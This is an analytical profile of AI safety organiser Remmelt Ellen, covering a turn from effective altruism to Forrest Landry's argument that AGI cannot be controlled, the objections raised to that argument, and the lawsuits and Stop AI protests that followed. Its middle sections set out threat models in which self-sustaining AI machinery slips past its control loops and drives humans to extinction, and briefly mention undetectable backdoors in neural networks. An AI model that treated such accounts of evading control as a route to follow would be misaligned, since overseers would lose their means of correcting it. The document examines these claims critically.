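# Remmelt Ellen's shift from effective altruism organiser to arguing that AGI cannot be made safe

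## From building effective altruism groups to doubting that AGI can be made safe

Remmelt Ellen is an AI safety organiser who co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands and helped to launch the training programme AI Safety Camp. Ellen later came to believe that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, based on an argument by the philosopher Forrest Landry. After studying the argument, Ellen left the effective altruism community and began to support lawsuits and protests against AI companies. Ellen still helps to run AI Safety Camp, where most teams do research that cannot reach its final goal if Landry is right.

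Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members fund malaria nets and cash transfers, campaign against factory farming, and worry about disasters that could end or cripple humanity. That last concern made EA a large early source of money and people for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from causing serious harm. Much of the field works on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or humanity want. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Ellen uses the term more specifically, for connected artificial parts that learn across domains and can maintain and reproduce themselves without humans.

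AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time programme in which teams of newcomers work on AI safety projects under a research lead. Ellen thought its main value was in letting people try research and see whether a job in the field would suit them, more than in the papers they produced.

### Services for a movement

Ellen began building the effective altruism (EA) movement in 2015, helping local groups in the Netherlands to run meetups and coordinating national conferences and retreats. In 2017 Ellen co-founded EA Netherlands as a registered charity, and oversaw its operations until mid-2020. Posting as Remmelt on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Ellen published a proposal for an AI safety research camp on 2 February 2018 and a piece on the first camp that June. Ellen helped to organise the first, third and fourth editions, and later rated the third and fourth the weakest. Ellen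 was burnt out during the third, and the fourth moved online because of the pandemic.

On 3 November 2020, Ellen asked forum readers for a steady income of around €1,000 a month. The post is the best evidence of what Ellen believed and did before encountering Landry's argument. Grantmakers had made six grants to services that Ellen ran, six individual EAs had helped with the rent, and Ellen had about a month's money left. Ellen asked donors to decide based on feedback from people who had used the services. The services included helping charities register so that Dutch donors could deduct their gifts from tax, coaching people who were starting new groups, suggesting changes of wording to the Centre for Effective Altruism's plans, and proposing an EA discount on a meal-replacement powder. Ellen also admitted to having taken on too many commitments, and was seriously considering a corporate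 job.

AI was one concern among several. The post gave two priorities, better coordinated decisions in the EA community and work to ensure that AI does not end in extinction. The second is tagged "edited 2022", so it cannot show how Ellen would have put it in 2020. Other parts of the post are more reliable evidence. Ellen gave an example of a gap worth filling, which was that AI safety researchers in 2017 had concentrated on a single self-improving AI and had not written about AI agents that negotiate on behalf of different customers. Ellen also wondered how to bring doctoral students and their supervisors into a safety group in Amsterdam, and whether to professionalise the camp's management. These concerns suggest that Ellen thought the field needed more research and better organisation, and none of them implies that the problem had no solution.

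Ellen already criticised funders, but this was about how they treated small projects. Ellen complained that they would pay the basic costs of a new service but rarely go back to find out how useful it had been or pay for the work behind it.

### The list of blindspots

In March 2021 Ellen posted a broader criticism, *Some blindspots in rationality and effective altruism*. It grew out of an email to the podcaster Julia Galef, who had discussed the economist Glen Weyl's criticisms of EA with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Ellen thought Galef and Buterin had both missed Weyl's point that EAs affect people whose perspectives they seldom hear. Ellen had read about 150 psychology papers to work out what the community tended to overlook.

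Six habits on the resulting list matter for what came later. According to Ellen, EAs and rationalists (an overlapping community devoted to clearer reasoning) look to the future more than the past, and to distant things more than near ones. They sort things into precise abstract types and lose the context. They see fixed structures and independent individuals where others might see processes and relations. They treat what they study as external to themselves, so they are slow to notice their own culture and its effects on society.

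The tone was friendly. Ellen wrote "our community" and acknowledged being one of the rationalists with too little experience of other cultures. Ellen had also written that machine learning researchers had "overturned" Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of a single self-improving AGI. When a reader on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, objected, Ellen conceded the point and changed the word to "disputed". Yudkowsky is one of the founders of the alignment field, and the researchers Ellen had in mind, including Paul Christiano, also worked on AI safety. So in 2021 Ellen was still taking sides within alignment research, criticising the field's view as too narrow without claiming that its problem could not be solved.

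### Landry's draft

Forrest Landry came from well outside that field. An admiring profile on a Mormon transhumanist website, *Forrest Landry*, describes a third-generation master woodworker from rural Maine who founded Magic Flight, a company known for its portable vaporizer, and who worked on large software systems for American federal agencies, including the FBI and the defence research agency DARPA. He spent decades on a book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*, in which he tries to give a precise account of what exists and what it is to know. The profile emphasises metaphysics, craft and the design of large systems. Landry did have an audience. The host of The Jim Rutt Show counts at least six appearances by him on the podcast in *Transcript of EP 181*, from an episode on AI risk. But Ellen acknowledged that few people in AI safety knew of him.

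Ellen described the encounter in a short forum post dated 27 December 2022. In about August 2021, Ellen had read a draft in which Landry claimed to have shown that AGI cannot be made safe. Ellen disliked the ambiguous prose and the author's confidence, and wondered whether that confidence was self-reinforcing. The draft also proposed no action, and there seemed to be none to take if its conclusion was right. Still, some of its points stayed with Ellen. Ellen was busy with research programmes and let the matter drop until a mutual contact, who also had doubts about the draft, urged Ellen to summarise it for LessWrong.

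While drafting that summary, Ellen noticed that the argument fell under all six blindspots. In outline, Landry's argument concerns what a whole population of artificial parts does to its surroundings over a long time, so a reader who pictures one bounded agent with fixed goals will tend to miss it.

Ellen remembered drawing up the list just before starting the summary, but the list went up on 21 March 2021, about five months before the calculated date of the first reading. Ellen may have written the account well before posting it, or may have remembered the events as closer together than they were. If the list came first, Ellen cannot have tailored it to fit Landry. Ellen would also have come to the draft already convinced that the community overlooks arguments of this kind, which could have made Ellen patient with a strange text, perhaps too patient.

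Landry's comments on the summary raised new questions, and in about January 2022 the two spoke for three hours. Landry said the call would equip Ellen to answer common objections and so persuade others in AI safety. Ellen replied that the job was to find out whether the arguments made sense. Some of Landry's answers were clear, but others sounded to Ellen like "word salad", with terms that seemed to be defined only by one another. Landry dismissed many follow-up questions as tangents. Ellen compared the experience to being pushed blindly down a narrow valley.

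Ellen left the call unconvinced, or at least unsettled, and the change of mind happened over the following months. Ellen reported probing and cross-checking the arguments until Landry's way of defining concepts seemed sensible, and attributed the earlier discomfort to unfamiliarity. By the end of 2022, Ellen was explaining the arguments to researchers who were as impatient as Ellen had been. Seven attempts at a summary had failed to produce one that readers could follow without a conversation. In a later comment, Ellen put the number of attempts at ten or more.

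This is an unusually frank record of how a person changed their mind, but it is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Ellen does not say which premise or step turned doubt into agreement, and describes no check by anyone with relevant expertise and no stake in the answer. Months of study with an argument's author can bring real understanding of something unfamiliar, but they can also make a bad argument feel natural, because the student learns to think in its vocabulary. The student can't easily tell which has happened, and the failed summaries are consistent with both. Christiano took the harsher view, and a commenter under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a 2024 fundraising post by Ellen and fellow organiser Linda Linsefors, quoted him as saying that scientists would probably consider Landry's writing crankery.

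The effect on Ellen's own output was abrupt. The forum list shows a post on 3 January 2022 with two "tentative concerns" about a funder's work on macroeconomic policy, then nothing until 19 December. Nineteen posts followed in twenty days. In the first, Ellen argued that mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to work out what a neural network computes by examining its inner parts, does not and cannot contribute to the long-term safety of AGI. Ellen had supported a wave of interpretability teams at the camp in 2021, and later recalled thinking it was "cool research".

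### Money and people for the AI companies

Ellen also complains, independently of Landry, that EA and AI safety people helped to build the companies now racing towards AGI. In July 2023 Ellen asked on the EA Forum what funding from these communities had led to. The direct examples were early investments in DeepMind by Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major AI safety donor, and a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to EA. They also included investments in Anthropic by Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, which put in $500 million.

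The OpenAI figure is right. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $10 million a year for three years in general support, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. Ellen relied on press coverage for the FTX sum and gave no amount for DeepMind. Open Philanthropy made a grant to what was then a non-profit and got a board seat with it, while the backers of DeepMind and Anthropic were investors who stood to profit.

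Ellen also listed indirect help, including job recommendations from the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours, a conference where DeepMind's founders met their first big investor, and AISC's research training. The last item was a criticism of Ellen's own work, since some of the camp's alumni had taken jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind.

Ellen later argued that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI kept the organisation afloat after Musk, its biggest backer, left. Around that time, OpenAI told supporters in a notice that it was looking for a broader base of funders, which suggests that it needed money but does not show that $10 million a year was decisive. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one respondent called it a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant, and recalled that its co-founder Sam Altman had been relaxed about whether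 Open Philanthropy joined.

One person who replied to Ellen's question thought the grant was probably the best that Open Philanthropy had ever made, because the board seat brought influence and led OpenAI to put more weight on alignment. The same person guessed that people with EA motives who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by somewhere between six months and three years. If that is even roughly right, the money matters much less than the staff, and the main question is whether influence inside a company is worth losing that much time. Another commenter thought that even a tiny speed-up could outweigh the benefits. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure either the benefits of influence or the harm from the speed-up.

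A person could accept this criticism and still believe that alignment is solvable, in which case the lost time must be weighed against better research. Landry concluded that no method can keep AGI safe. If that is true, safety work at these companies can never make up for the speed-up, and can only make the companies look more responsible than they are. Ellen came to roughly this view.

### Leaving

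In 2023 Ellen was trying to raise money for lawsuits on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public, when a potential donor objected to the hostile tone of Ellen's Twitter posts. Ellen, who had started in movement-building in 2015, replied, "I never imagined myself to become this critical". Ellen described a hundred or more conversations with EAs, rationalists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future), after which the other person had carried on as before. Ellen did not expect that to change, because people who had built a career in alignment would not easily abandon it and their funding came mostly from people in tech. Ellen also said that researchers had ignored private warnings about the AI companies years earlier. Both the conversations and the warnings are known only from Ellen's account, and the people Ellen failed to persuade may have been stubborn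 or may have found the argument weak.

No public source dates Ellen's break with EA, which may not have happened at a single moment. A January 2025 copy of Ellen's Manifund profile mentions co-founding EA Netherlands but not leaving EA. By the end of March 2025, Ellen's EA Forum profile included a note saying that Ellen was no longer part of EA because of "overreaches" by the community and its philosophy. In a later version of the note, Ellen wrote that core people had led technocratic projects with "ruinous downside risks", that the philosophy put influencing consequences above enabling people to choose together, and that the culture was bent on winning converts to both without listening closely enough to take in other perspectives.

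The complaint about listening dates from the 2021 blindspots post, and the one about collective choice resembles what Ellen had heard in Weyl's criticisms. The charge about ruinous projects is consistent with the case against funding AI companies. Landry's argument is not among the reasons, although the same profile opens with a link to Ellen's explanation of it.

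## The argument that AGI cannot be controlled, and the objections to it

Ellen set out the argument at length on 2 June 2023 in a forum post, *The Control Problem*, and credited Landry with all the technical reasoning in it. Ellen suspects that safe AGI is like the perpetual motion machine, which inventors pursued for centuries before physicists understood that none could work. Ellen proposed that researchers could define "control", "AGI" and "stays safe" exactly, write down the rules that any physical system must obey, and check whether the three are compatible, instead of testing one design after another. Ellen supplied the definitions and explained informally why they should clash, but left out the formal reasoning to keep the post short.

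### Definitions

Ellen defines AGI mainly by self-sufficiency, but also requires its parts to be made of hard artificial materials that stay stable in the conditions people live in. A fully automated economy would qualify even if no single mind directed it, while a chatbot that outdid every scientist would not as long as people still ran the power stations and chip factories. In 2023 Ellen placed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, somewhere between narrow and general AI.

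Ellen's standard of safety is low in that AGI only has to avoid killing everyone, whether or not it does what people want. It is still demanding, because someone has to guarantee that the risk of extinction will stay below an acceptable limit over the long term, in practice decades to centuries, for every later version of the machinery. Ellen does not specify the limit.

Ellen borrows a definition of control from earlier work on impossibility results, under which one system controls another if it can steer the other into a chosen set of states. Ellen argues that anything that keeps AGI safe, including any alignment method, has to run as a loop of five steps, and suggests limits at each step.

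1. **Detect.** Sensors pick up signals from the surroundings and from the hardware itself. But sensors are local while effects spread widely, and noise and data compression lose detail.
2. **Model.** The machinery builds a representation of its environment. The environment is more complex than the machinery, and it will supply inputs that lead the machinery to learn code nobody can foresee.
3. **Simulate.** The machinery works out how effects will spread. In chaotic systems tiny differences grow into large ones, and some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to let them run.
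4. **Compare.** The machinery measures the predicted effects against reference values that stand for what humans need. Very different effects have to fit on common scales, and somebody has to choose between values that people dispute.
5. **Correct.** The machinery acts on the environment to prevent or undo harm. Correction takes time, and actuators, like sensors, reach only some places.

Ellen wrote most of these limits as questions for academics, so they suggest where to look for a proof more than they supply part of one. Ellen claims that the gaps multiply from step to step and that errors then build up over time. Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete, and asks whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. That is the right test, but Ellen doesn't measure either amount. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking individual air molecules,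 because only the average matters. To prove that control of AGI falls short, Ellen must show that some of the untracked effects would be lethal and would stay beyond control until it is too late.

### No guarantee, or certain extinction

Ellen draws two conclusions, one much weaker than the other. The weaker one, uncontainability, is that no one can soundly guarantee that AGI's long-term risk of killing all humans will stay below an acceptable level. AGI could still turn out to be harmless, but Ellen considers the lack of a guarantee sufficient reason never to build it. Ellen favours precaution because there are many more ways to break the conditions people depend on than to sustain them.

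The stronger conclusion is that the chance of extinction inevitably approaches certainty over the long term. A reader can reject this and still accept the weaker conclusion, and the case for a ban depends only on the weaker one.

Ellen draws on Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has collected dozens of results from different fields that may limit control over AI. Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. If he is right, researchers have been relying on an unproven assumption, though the problem could still turn out to be solvable. The results he collected concern the limits of control, so they are mainly relevant to uncontainability. The claim that AGI must end in extinction comes from Landry.

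### Selection among the parts

AGI, as Ellen defines it, is a population of parts. Hardware wears out, so the machinery has to make replacements, which requires running mines, chemical plants and chip factories. The parts vary because the machinery keeps learning new code and copies it onto hardware that is never quite identical. Each part also has side effects on its surroundings that are unrelated to its intended function. Some of these effects make the machinery more likely to repair or copy the same kind of part, so parts with such effects become more common. Over time, the population turns its surroundings into a place that suits hardware. Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material the parts are made of.

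Alignment researchers were already worried about instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means. For example, a system might plan to build more computers because computing power helps with almost any goal. This danger comes from the system's planning, so researchers can hope to remove it by giving the system better goals. Substrate-needs convergence requires no plan. Ellen compared it to the evolution of feathers, which small dinosaurs had no motive to grow. If Ellen is right, even perfectly benevolent goals would not save anyone, because the parts that the goals run on are subject to selection.

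Ellen's main example of the conflict between hardware and people is temperature. Making silicon chips takes heat above 1,400 °C, while computation runs best in extreme cold, because cold conductors have less electrical resistance. Human tissue burns in such heat, and the water in it freezes below 0 °C. The example proves little on its own, since chip factories already keep their furnaces close to people who work in comfort. Ellen acknowledges that temperature is misleading, because machinery can measure it and control it locally, and expects the real trouble to come from innumerable subtler conditions that hardware needs and built-in controls would miss. Elsewhere Ellen mentions toxic chemicals and a lack of oxygen and water, but machinery can measure those too. The argument depends on some conditions being both lethal everywhere and nearly impossible to detect, and Ellen gives no worked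 example of one.

Error correction could even help the dangerous parts to spread, according to Ellen. If a control system removes every part whose harmful effects it can detect, the harmful parts that remain are the ones it cannot detect. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an excerpt that Ellen posted separately in December 2023, compares them to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite whose tiny piece of code can take over a far more capable animal. It makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so that a cat eats the rat and the parasite reaches its next host. Ellen notes that the analogy is flawed because the new variants need not harm the AGI that carries them. Ellen argues that the safeguards would harm the AGI by holding back its growth for the benefit of humans, and expects selection to remove them as it would a faulty immune system.

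Landry estimates that selection of this kind would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen gives several reasons why this would take so much less time than the roughly 3.7 billion years life on Earth took to produce a species that could start a mass extinction. The machinery would start with working code, could copy it quickly and exactly, and could build new hardware in days or months. Earth's conditions also suit hardware much less than they suit living things, so the machinery would have more to change. These are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but they do not establish the 500-year figure, and Ellen reports no calculation behind it. The timing matters because one reader, who thought convergence might eventually be inevitable, also thought people could accept it if it took long enough.

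### The step to 99 per cent

Stop AI, a protest group that Ellen helped to organise, had put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%, on the grounds that nobody could prove AGI safe. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (October 2024), Ellen called this a reasoning leap but defended the figure with a longer argument. Ellen argued that complex systems that interact with the world eventually fail in unexpected ways. AGI would manage conditions across the whole environment, so its failures would build up towards lethality "at some unknown rate". Given enough time, the repeated chance of failure would take the risk above 99%. Ellen gave the limits of control and substrate-needs convergence as reasons why nothing would stop this.

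Whether the total gets that high depends on how the rate changes. The examples here use invented numbers, not Ellen's. If the chance of extinction is 1% every year, the chance of surviving 500 years is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%, so the total risk is about 99.3%. At a constant 0.1% a year, the total is only about 39%. If the risk is 1% in the first period and halves in each later one, as the machinery or its overseers learn from mistakes, the total levels off at about 2%. To pass 99% within Landry's 500 years, the yearly risk has to average about 0.9%. Over unlimited time it can be lower, as long as it doesn't fall towards zero too fast. Ellen calls the rate unknown, and so needs a separate argument that it stays high enough.

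One commenter made almost this objection, arguing that any system that reflects on its own reliability would look for ways to fail less often, and that it could split into several largely independent agents so that the rest could stop one that went wrong. Ellen replied that there are fundamental limits to how far machinery can improve its own control. The commenter had looked through the theorems Ellen cited, did not think the ones they knew supported this, and asked how any of them would limit reliability. Ellen pointed to an unfinished mathematical model instead. On the idea of independent agents, Ellen said that a human democracy works because its members have similar needs, whereas machines and humans do not.

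### Whether intelligence can hold selection back

In Ellen's argument, selection could keep the rate up, since it would go on producing new dangers after the machinery had dealt with the old ones. A LessWrong commenter called Mitchell liked this way of thinking but thought Ellen had shown a practical difficulty and called it a logical impossibility. Mitchell suggested that machines could leave for other planets, live in symbiosis with biological life, or keep up a culture of restraint, as Hindus have done by treating cows as sacred.

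Ellen answered that a population of machines does not make decisions as a unit. He argued that some would stay on Earth, where resources are easier to get, and that humanity would survive only if virtually all of them showed restraint. Ellen added that cows and people need almost the same environment, and that Hinduism, at about 4,000 years old, is young by the standards of human evolution. Those 4,000 years are still eight times as long as the period Landry estimated, though Ellen expects machines to evolve much faster than people do.

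Ellen also told Mitchell that if AGI control were unsolvable in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI companies. That may well be true, but being unsolvable in practice is a weaker claim than the one Ellen made in *The Control Problem*, that AGI "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans".

Mitchell then asked what about the real world would defeat every possible mind, however well engineered. Ellen's answer was a "fundamental inequality" between control and evolution. Control works only through the signals that the machinery can sense, process and send out, while evolution works through every physical effect of every part, and each added part brings many new interactions. Backup safeguards like those in aircraft would not help, because an aircraft stays the same and AGI keeps changing.

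Most of the dispute is about this inequality, which settles less than Ellen thinks. A larger space of effects gives selection more to act on, but selection also needs variants that persist and are copied. A control system might limit copying without understanding every side effect, for instance by allowing only approved designs. Ellen would reply that variants can spread by routes nobody has thought to guard. That is possible, but it does not show that they must. Ellen reported that a reader of the exchange found the claim that evolution will overwhelm control "more asserted than proven".

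Tamsin Leake, who was working on a mathematically specified goal that a powerful AI could safely pursue, asked Ellen to suppose that such work had succeeded. An aligned AI that dominated the world would foresee the effects of selection and ensure that its own decisions determined conditions on Earth. It could design a successor with error correction so good that practically no copy would ever be corrupted. If it found no safe way to keep existing, it would shut down every AI, including itself.

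Ellen thought that Leake was treating error correction as magic. Repairing a flipped bit is easy because engineers know what the bit should have been. It is much harder to say what counts as an error in a neural network, where an attacker can hide a backdoor that inspection will not find. This reply has some force. Good coding can make copying errors as rare as anyone likes, and without variation there is no selection, as another reader observed. But a system that learns changes its code by design, which reintroduces variation. An aligned AI could try to test new code before spreading it, but Ellen doubts any test could cover all the ways the code might later interact with the world.

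Ellen told Leake, "The burden of proof is on you." That is reasonable when deciding whether to build AGI, since people who want to risk everyone's lives should show that the risk is small. But Ellen was also claiming that safety is impossible, and the burden of proving that falls on Ellen. A commenter under *The convergent dynamic we missed* made this point by listing several ways AGI might be kept safe, including copies that keep checking one another and a move to biological hardware, and noting that only one would have to work. Ellen replied that machinery made of something like living cells would no longer be artificial and would lose the abilities that people expect of AGI, while any standardised hardware would still be exposed to selection. Ellen also argued that copies could not solve the problem, because methods that repair flipped bits would not work for failures across a network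 of automated factories.

In a comment on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa observed that failures in semiconductor factories do not pile up until everyone inside is dead, because people and automated systems notice errors and correct them. Ellen replied that factories are safe partly because they depend on people. A plant that killed too many workers would lose its staff, and the wider economy that supplies it also needs healthy people. Lethal designs therefore tend to disappear even when nobody has traced all their effects. Self-sufficient machinery would not face this pressure, leaving only its built-in controls to prevent such harm.

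This is one of Ellen's better points, and it would matter even if substrate-needs convergence were wrong. It gives a reason not to assume that AGI would be safe just because today's factories are. It does not establish that the built-in controls would fail.

Kwa also compared the argument with a paper by Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, on how natural selection could favour dangerous AI. Hendrycks proposed countermeasures such as carefully designing AI agents' motives, constraining what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. Kwa did not see how anyone could be 99% confident of extinction if people can make benign systems spread more than harmful ones, especially as respected scientists have often got evolutionary arguments wrong. Ellen took these errors as a reason for extra care in modelling evolution, though they are also a reason for less confidence.

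Ellen's broader answer to such proposals is that once machines could do all the work better than humans, they would gain nothing from trading with them, so selection would favour machines that stopped trading. That follows only if the institutions have already lost the power to decide which machines spread, and Hendrycks's proposals are meant to preserve that power.

### Attempts at a formal model

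The unfinished model that Ellen mentioned is a collaboration between Landry and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future and threats to human survival. It uses an idea from hash functions, which scramble an input so thoroughly that changing one character produces an unrelated output. Sandberg proposed representing the AGI and its control system as mathematical functions with binary outputs. Researchers would vary how complex and how "hashy" the functions are (how much they mix information). They would then look for limits on any control system's ability to keep the AGI's output within a desired range.

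In this model, some of the sequences of actions that AGI could take would lead to human extinction. If the lethal sequences are close together, a simple rule can keep the AGI away from them. If they are finely mixed with harmless ones, a control system much simpler than the AGI may be unable to tell them apart. A theorem could show how much control is possible for a given degree of mixing. Someone would still have to find out how mixed the sequences really are, and whether engineers could choose designs that keep the lethal ones separate. Ellen said that the model would use conservative assumptions on these points.

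Kwa read the research proposal and expected a result similar to Rice's theorem, which is that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs designed to be checkable. Kwa therefore expected the result's premises to be too strong and the result to be only slightly relevant to AI. Ellen thought such theorems were useful because they show that control has at least some limits, though few of the critics had denied this.

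In October 2024 Ellen acknowledged that the model was not yet in mathematical notation and that Sandberg was "somewhat distracted". One participant in the 2024 discussion recommended Will Petillo's post *Lenses of Control* as a concise prose introduction to the argument. In January 2025, in *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, Ellen asked people who make that claim to define each of their terms, and again expressed support for Sandberg's research. The request is fair, because the claim that some safe AGI could exist is much weaker than the claim that researchers will find it and companies will build it. Ellen published further restatements that year, including *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* and *Designing for perpetual control*. As of December 2026, neither Landry nor Sandberg appears to have published a formal proof of uncontainability or of convergence on extinction.

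## Lawsuits and protests against AI companies

If nobody can make AGI safe, the only way to avoid the danger is to stop companies from building it. In 2023 many people in AI safety were discussing a pause in AI development, which would require new laws or an agreement between governments. Ellen did not want to wait for either. AI companies need data, workers, customers and hardware, and Ellen wanted to restrict all four by helping groups already harmed by AI enforce existing laws.

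Artists and writers could use copyright law against companies that had copied their work from the web. Employment law could protect underpaid data workers, product-safety and false-advertising law could limit harmful uses, and environmental rules could limit pollution from making and running the hardware. Ellen was in touch with people in several of these groups, and with AI ethics researchers, who complained that the AI safety community had plenty of money and little interest in present harms. Ellen hoped that funding creatives without conditions would ease that conflict.

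### The lawsuit proposal

Ellen proposed a new organisation on the funding site Manifund, in *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*. The organisation would connect the leaders of harmed groups with legal experts and look for cases that could win injunctions (court orders to stop an activity).

In September 2023, during the EA Forum's week of debate about an AI pause, Ellen described a first project, which was to bring a case on behalf of creatives in the European Union. Creatives had already filed six class actions in the United States but none in the EU, where Ellen thought the law was on their side. Ellen cited a rule that exceptions to copyright must not harm the legitimate interests of rights holders, and concluded that commercial scraping was illegal. This conclusion was too confident, because the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows commercial text and data mining unless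 the rights holder has opted out.

Ellen preferred lawsuits to regulation based on risk assessments. Such regulation usually assumes that a technology will go ahead, and companies tend to help design and carry out the assessments. Ellen argued that the most companies can do in court is try not to lose. Ellen's model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find.

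A sympathetic reader developed the comparison. If people living near a proposed coal plant object to it because it would spoil their view, a climate campaigner should still help them, since a cancelled plant emits no carbon whatever the reason. The comparison works if the lawsuit stops the project. But a copyright case can also end with the company paying damages or buying a licence, after which it can go on training models. That would cost the company money and might delay it, but would fall far short of the permanent ban Ellen wants.

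Another reader thought the laws were badly aimed, because an AI that runs on nuclear power is as dangerous as one that runs on coal, and laws that apply after harm has occurred would come too late if a system suddenly became dangerous inside a laboratory. Ellen agreed about the power supply but did not expect sudden danger, because AGI would have to learn to cope with a complicated physical world. Restricting the industry piece by piece could work if Ellen is right, but it looks much less useful to someone who expects a system to become dangerous suddenly in a laboratory.

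The same reader warned that lost cases set bad precedents, and thought the US Federal Trade Commission had weakened itself by losing cases against tech companies. Ellen called this a strong point. Ellen wanted to prepare the European case more carefully than the US case over the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which the lawyers had made technical mistakes, such as describing Stable Diffusion's outputs as "mosaics". Ellen added that European civil-law courts do not set binding precedents, though judges look at earlier decisions.

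One forum reader expected that "nuisance lawsuits" would alienate sympathetic people inside AI companies and achieve little. Ellen answered that years of good relations had only helped the companies grow, and that animal welfare groups win commitments from companies by increasing public pressure. The reader conceded that working from the inside had not been enough, but still wanted to combine it with outside pressure.

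On Manifund, J C, the potential donor who had objected to the tone of Ellen's Twitter posts, asked how suing companies would cause less conflict than cooperating with them. Ellen replied that the aim was to reduce conflict between AI safety people and the groups AI was harming. Ellen considered some conflict with the companies inevitable, and called lawsuits "business as usual" because they dealt with specific harms and laws instead of ideology. J C was unconvinced, and complained that Ellen described opponents in negative terms without making accusations specific enough to answer. J C would rather have paid Ellen to lead a protest march.

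Another Manifund user thought J C was trying to discredit Ellen for criticising the community, and offered Ellen $500 outside the platform as a show of support. Ellen's Manifund account lists dozens of donations to AI Safety Camp and none to the lawsuit project. Ellen told J C that the site did not seem a good place to find collaborators, and that the project needed a funder who already accepted the criticisms of AI safety's past work with the companies. Ellen later helped arrange $50,000 for a documentary maker.

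Other people sued without the proposed organisation. Ellen kept a running list, *Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI*, which grew to at least fifteen entries, including a suit by Elon Musk. Most of the suits concerned data rights. Ellen expected many more about workers' rights, product liability and the environment, but reported that courts had partly dismissed a few cases and that a suit by a friend, Tony Trupia, had stalled.

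### The sit-in and the press release

Stop AI, the protest group that Ellen was helping to organise by October 2024, uses nonviolent civil disobedience to seek a permanent ban on AGI. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through Pause AI, a campaign to halt development of the most advanced AI, and according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) they bonded over the idea of direct action. Pause AI does not allow its volunteers to break the law. Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, told Fortune that she had "kicked them out" over this disagreement (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

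The new group announced it would block the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office with a sit-in on 21 October 2024. The protesters expected the police to arrest them, and planned to return after each release until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would use the necessity defence, arguing that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. They hoped winning would leave them free to keep blocking AI offices and data centres.

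Ellen thought several claims in the press release were too strong and published a commentary on it. One claim was that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking entrances. Ellen thought a small group could be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and attract public attention, but that stopping AI development would still need many communities to restrict data, work, uses and hardware. Ellen therefore saw the sit-in as an addition to the 2023 strategy.

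Ellen also objected to the press release's statement that AI experts put the chance of AGI causing extinction at 14–30%. Kirchner and Reichstadter's group had taken the 14% from one survey and the 30%, a median, from a smaller survey that Ellen thought had attracted people who were already worried. Ellen said combining them made no sense. A colleague argued that AI researchers understate the risk because they do not want to believe their profession could end the world. Ellen replied that researchers might just as well overstate it, because they had spent decades promoting the idea that powerful AI was near.

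The release also cited a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ellen expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about it, since answering a poll takes little commitment. Ellen also rejected the suggestion that AGI might arrive within the year.

Ellen defended the boldest claim, that the risk of extinction is more than 99%. Ellen had just described asking people to guess the probability of doom as "a lousy epistemic process", and preferred to examine their reasoning. But the press release included a probability, in bold and highlighted in red, with very little of the reasoning behind it.

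One reader, who was trying to help, thought this would hurt the cause. The reader expected that anyone who checked the figure would find that only a fringe of experts, even among those worried about AI, believed it, and would dismiss Stop AI as cranks. Climate protesters, by contrast, could point to a large body of scientific work. The reader also disliked the capital letters and exclamation marks, and suggested testing future texts on people who had never heard of AI safety.

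A second reader doubted that the figure mattered so much, because climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion still attract followers despite making claims about human extinction that scientists do not support. Ellen broadly agreed with the first reader and promised to use the advice. Neither reader pointed out that a headline of 99% with no time scale sounds like a warning about the next few years, although Ellen's argument is about the long term.

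### Sam Kirchner's expulsion

A year later, Stop AI's members were arguing about how frightening their message should be. In October 2025 they elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted to offer more hope. Kirchner left a meeting on 16 November after disagreeing with the other organisers about the wording for a demonstration. Hall alleges that Kirchner came to him that evening to demand access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. According to Hall, Kirchner apologised the next morning but said that "the nonviolence ship" had sailed for him.

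Stop AI expelled Kirchner. On 21 November he failed to appear in court over an earlier protest, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day over threats that the authorities believed had come from him. Goldman reported that callers had told the police he was threatening to murder people there. Stop AI said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon. In 2026, members said they had not seen him since.

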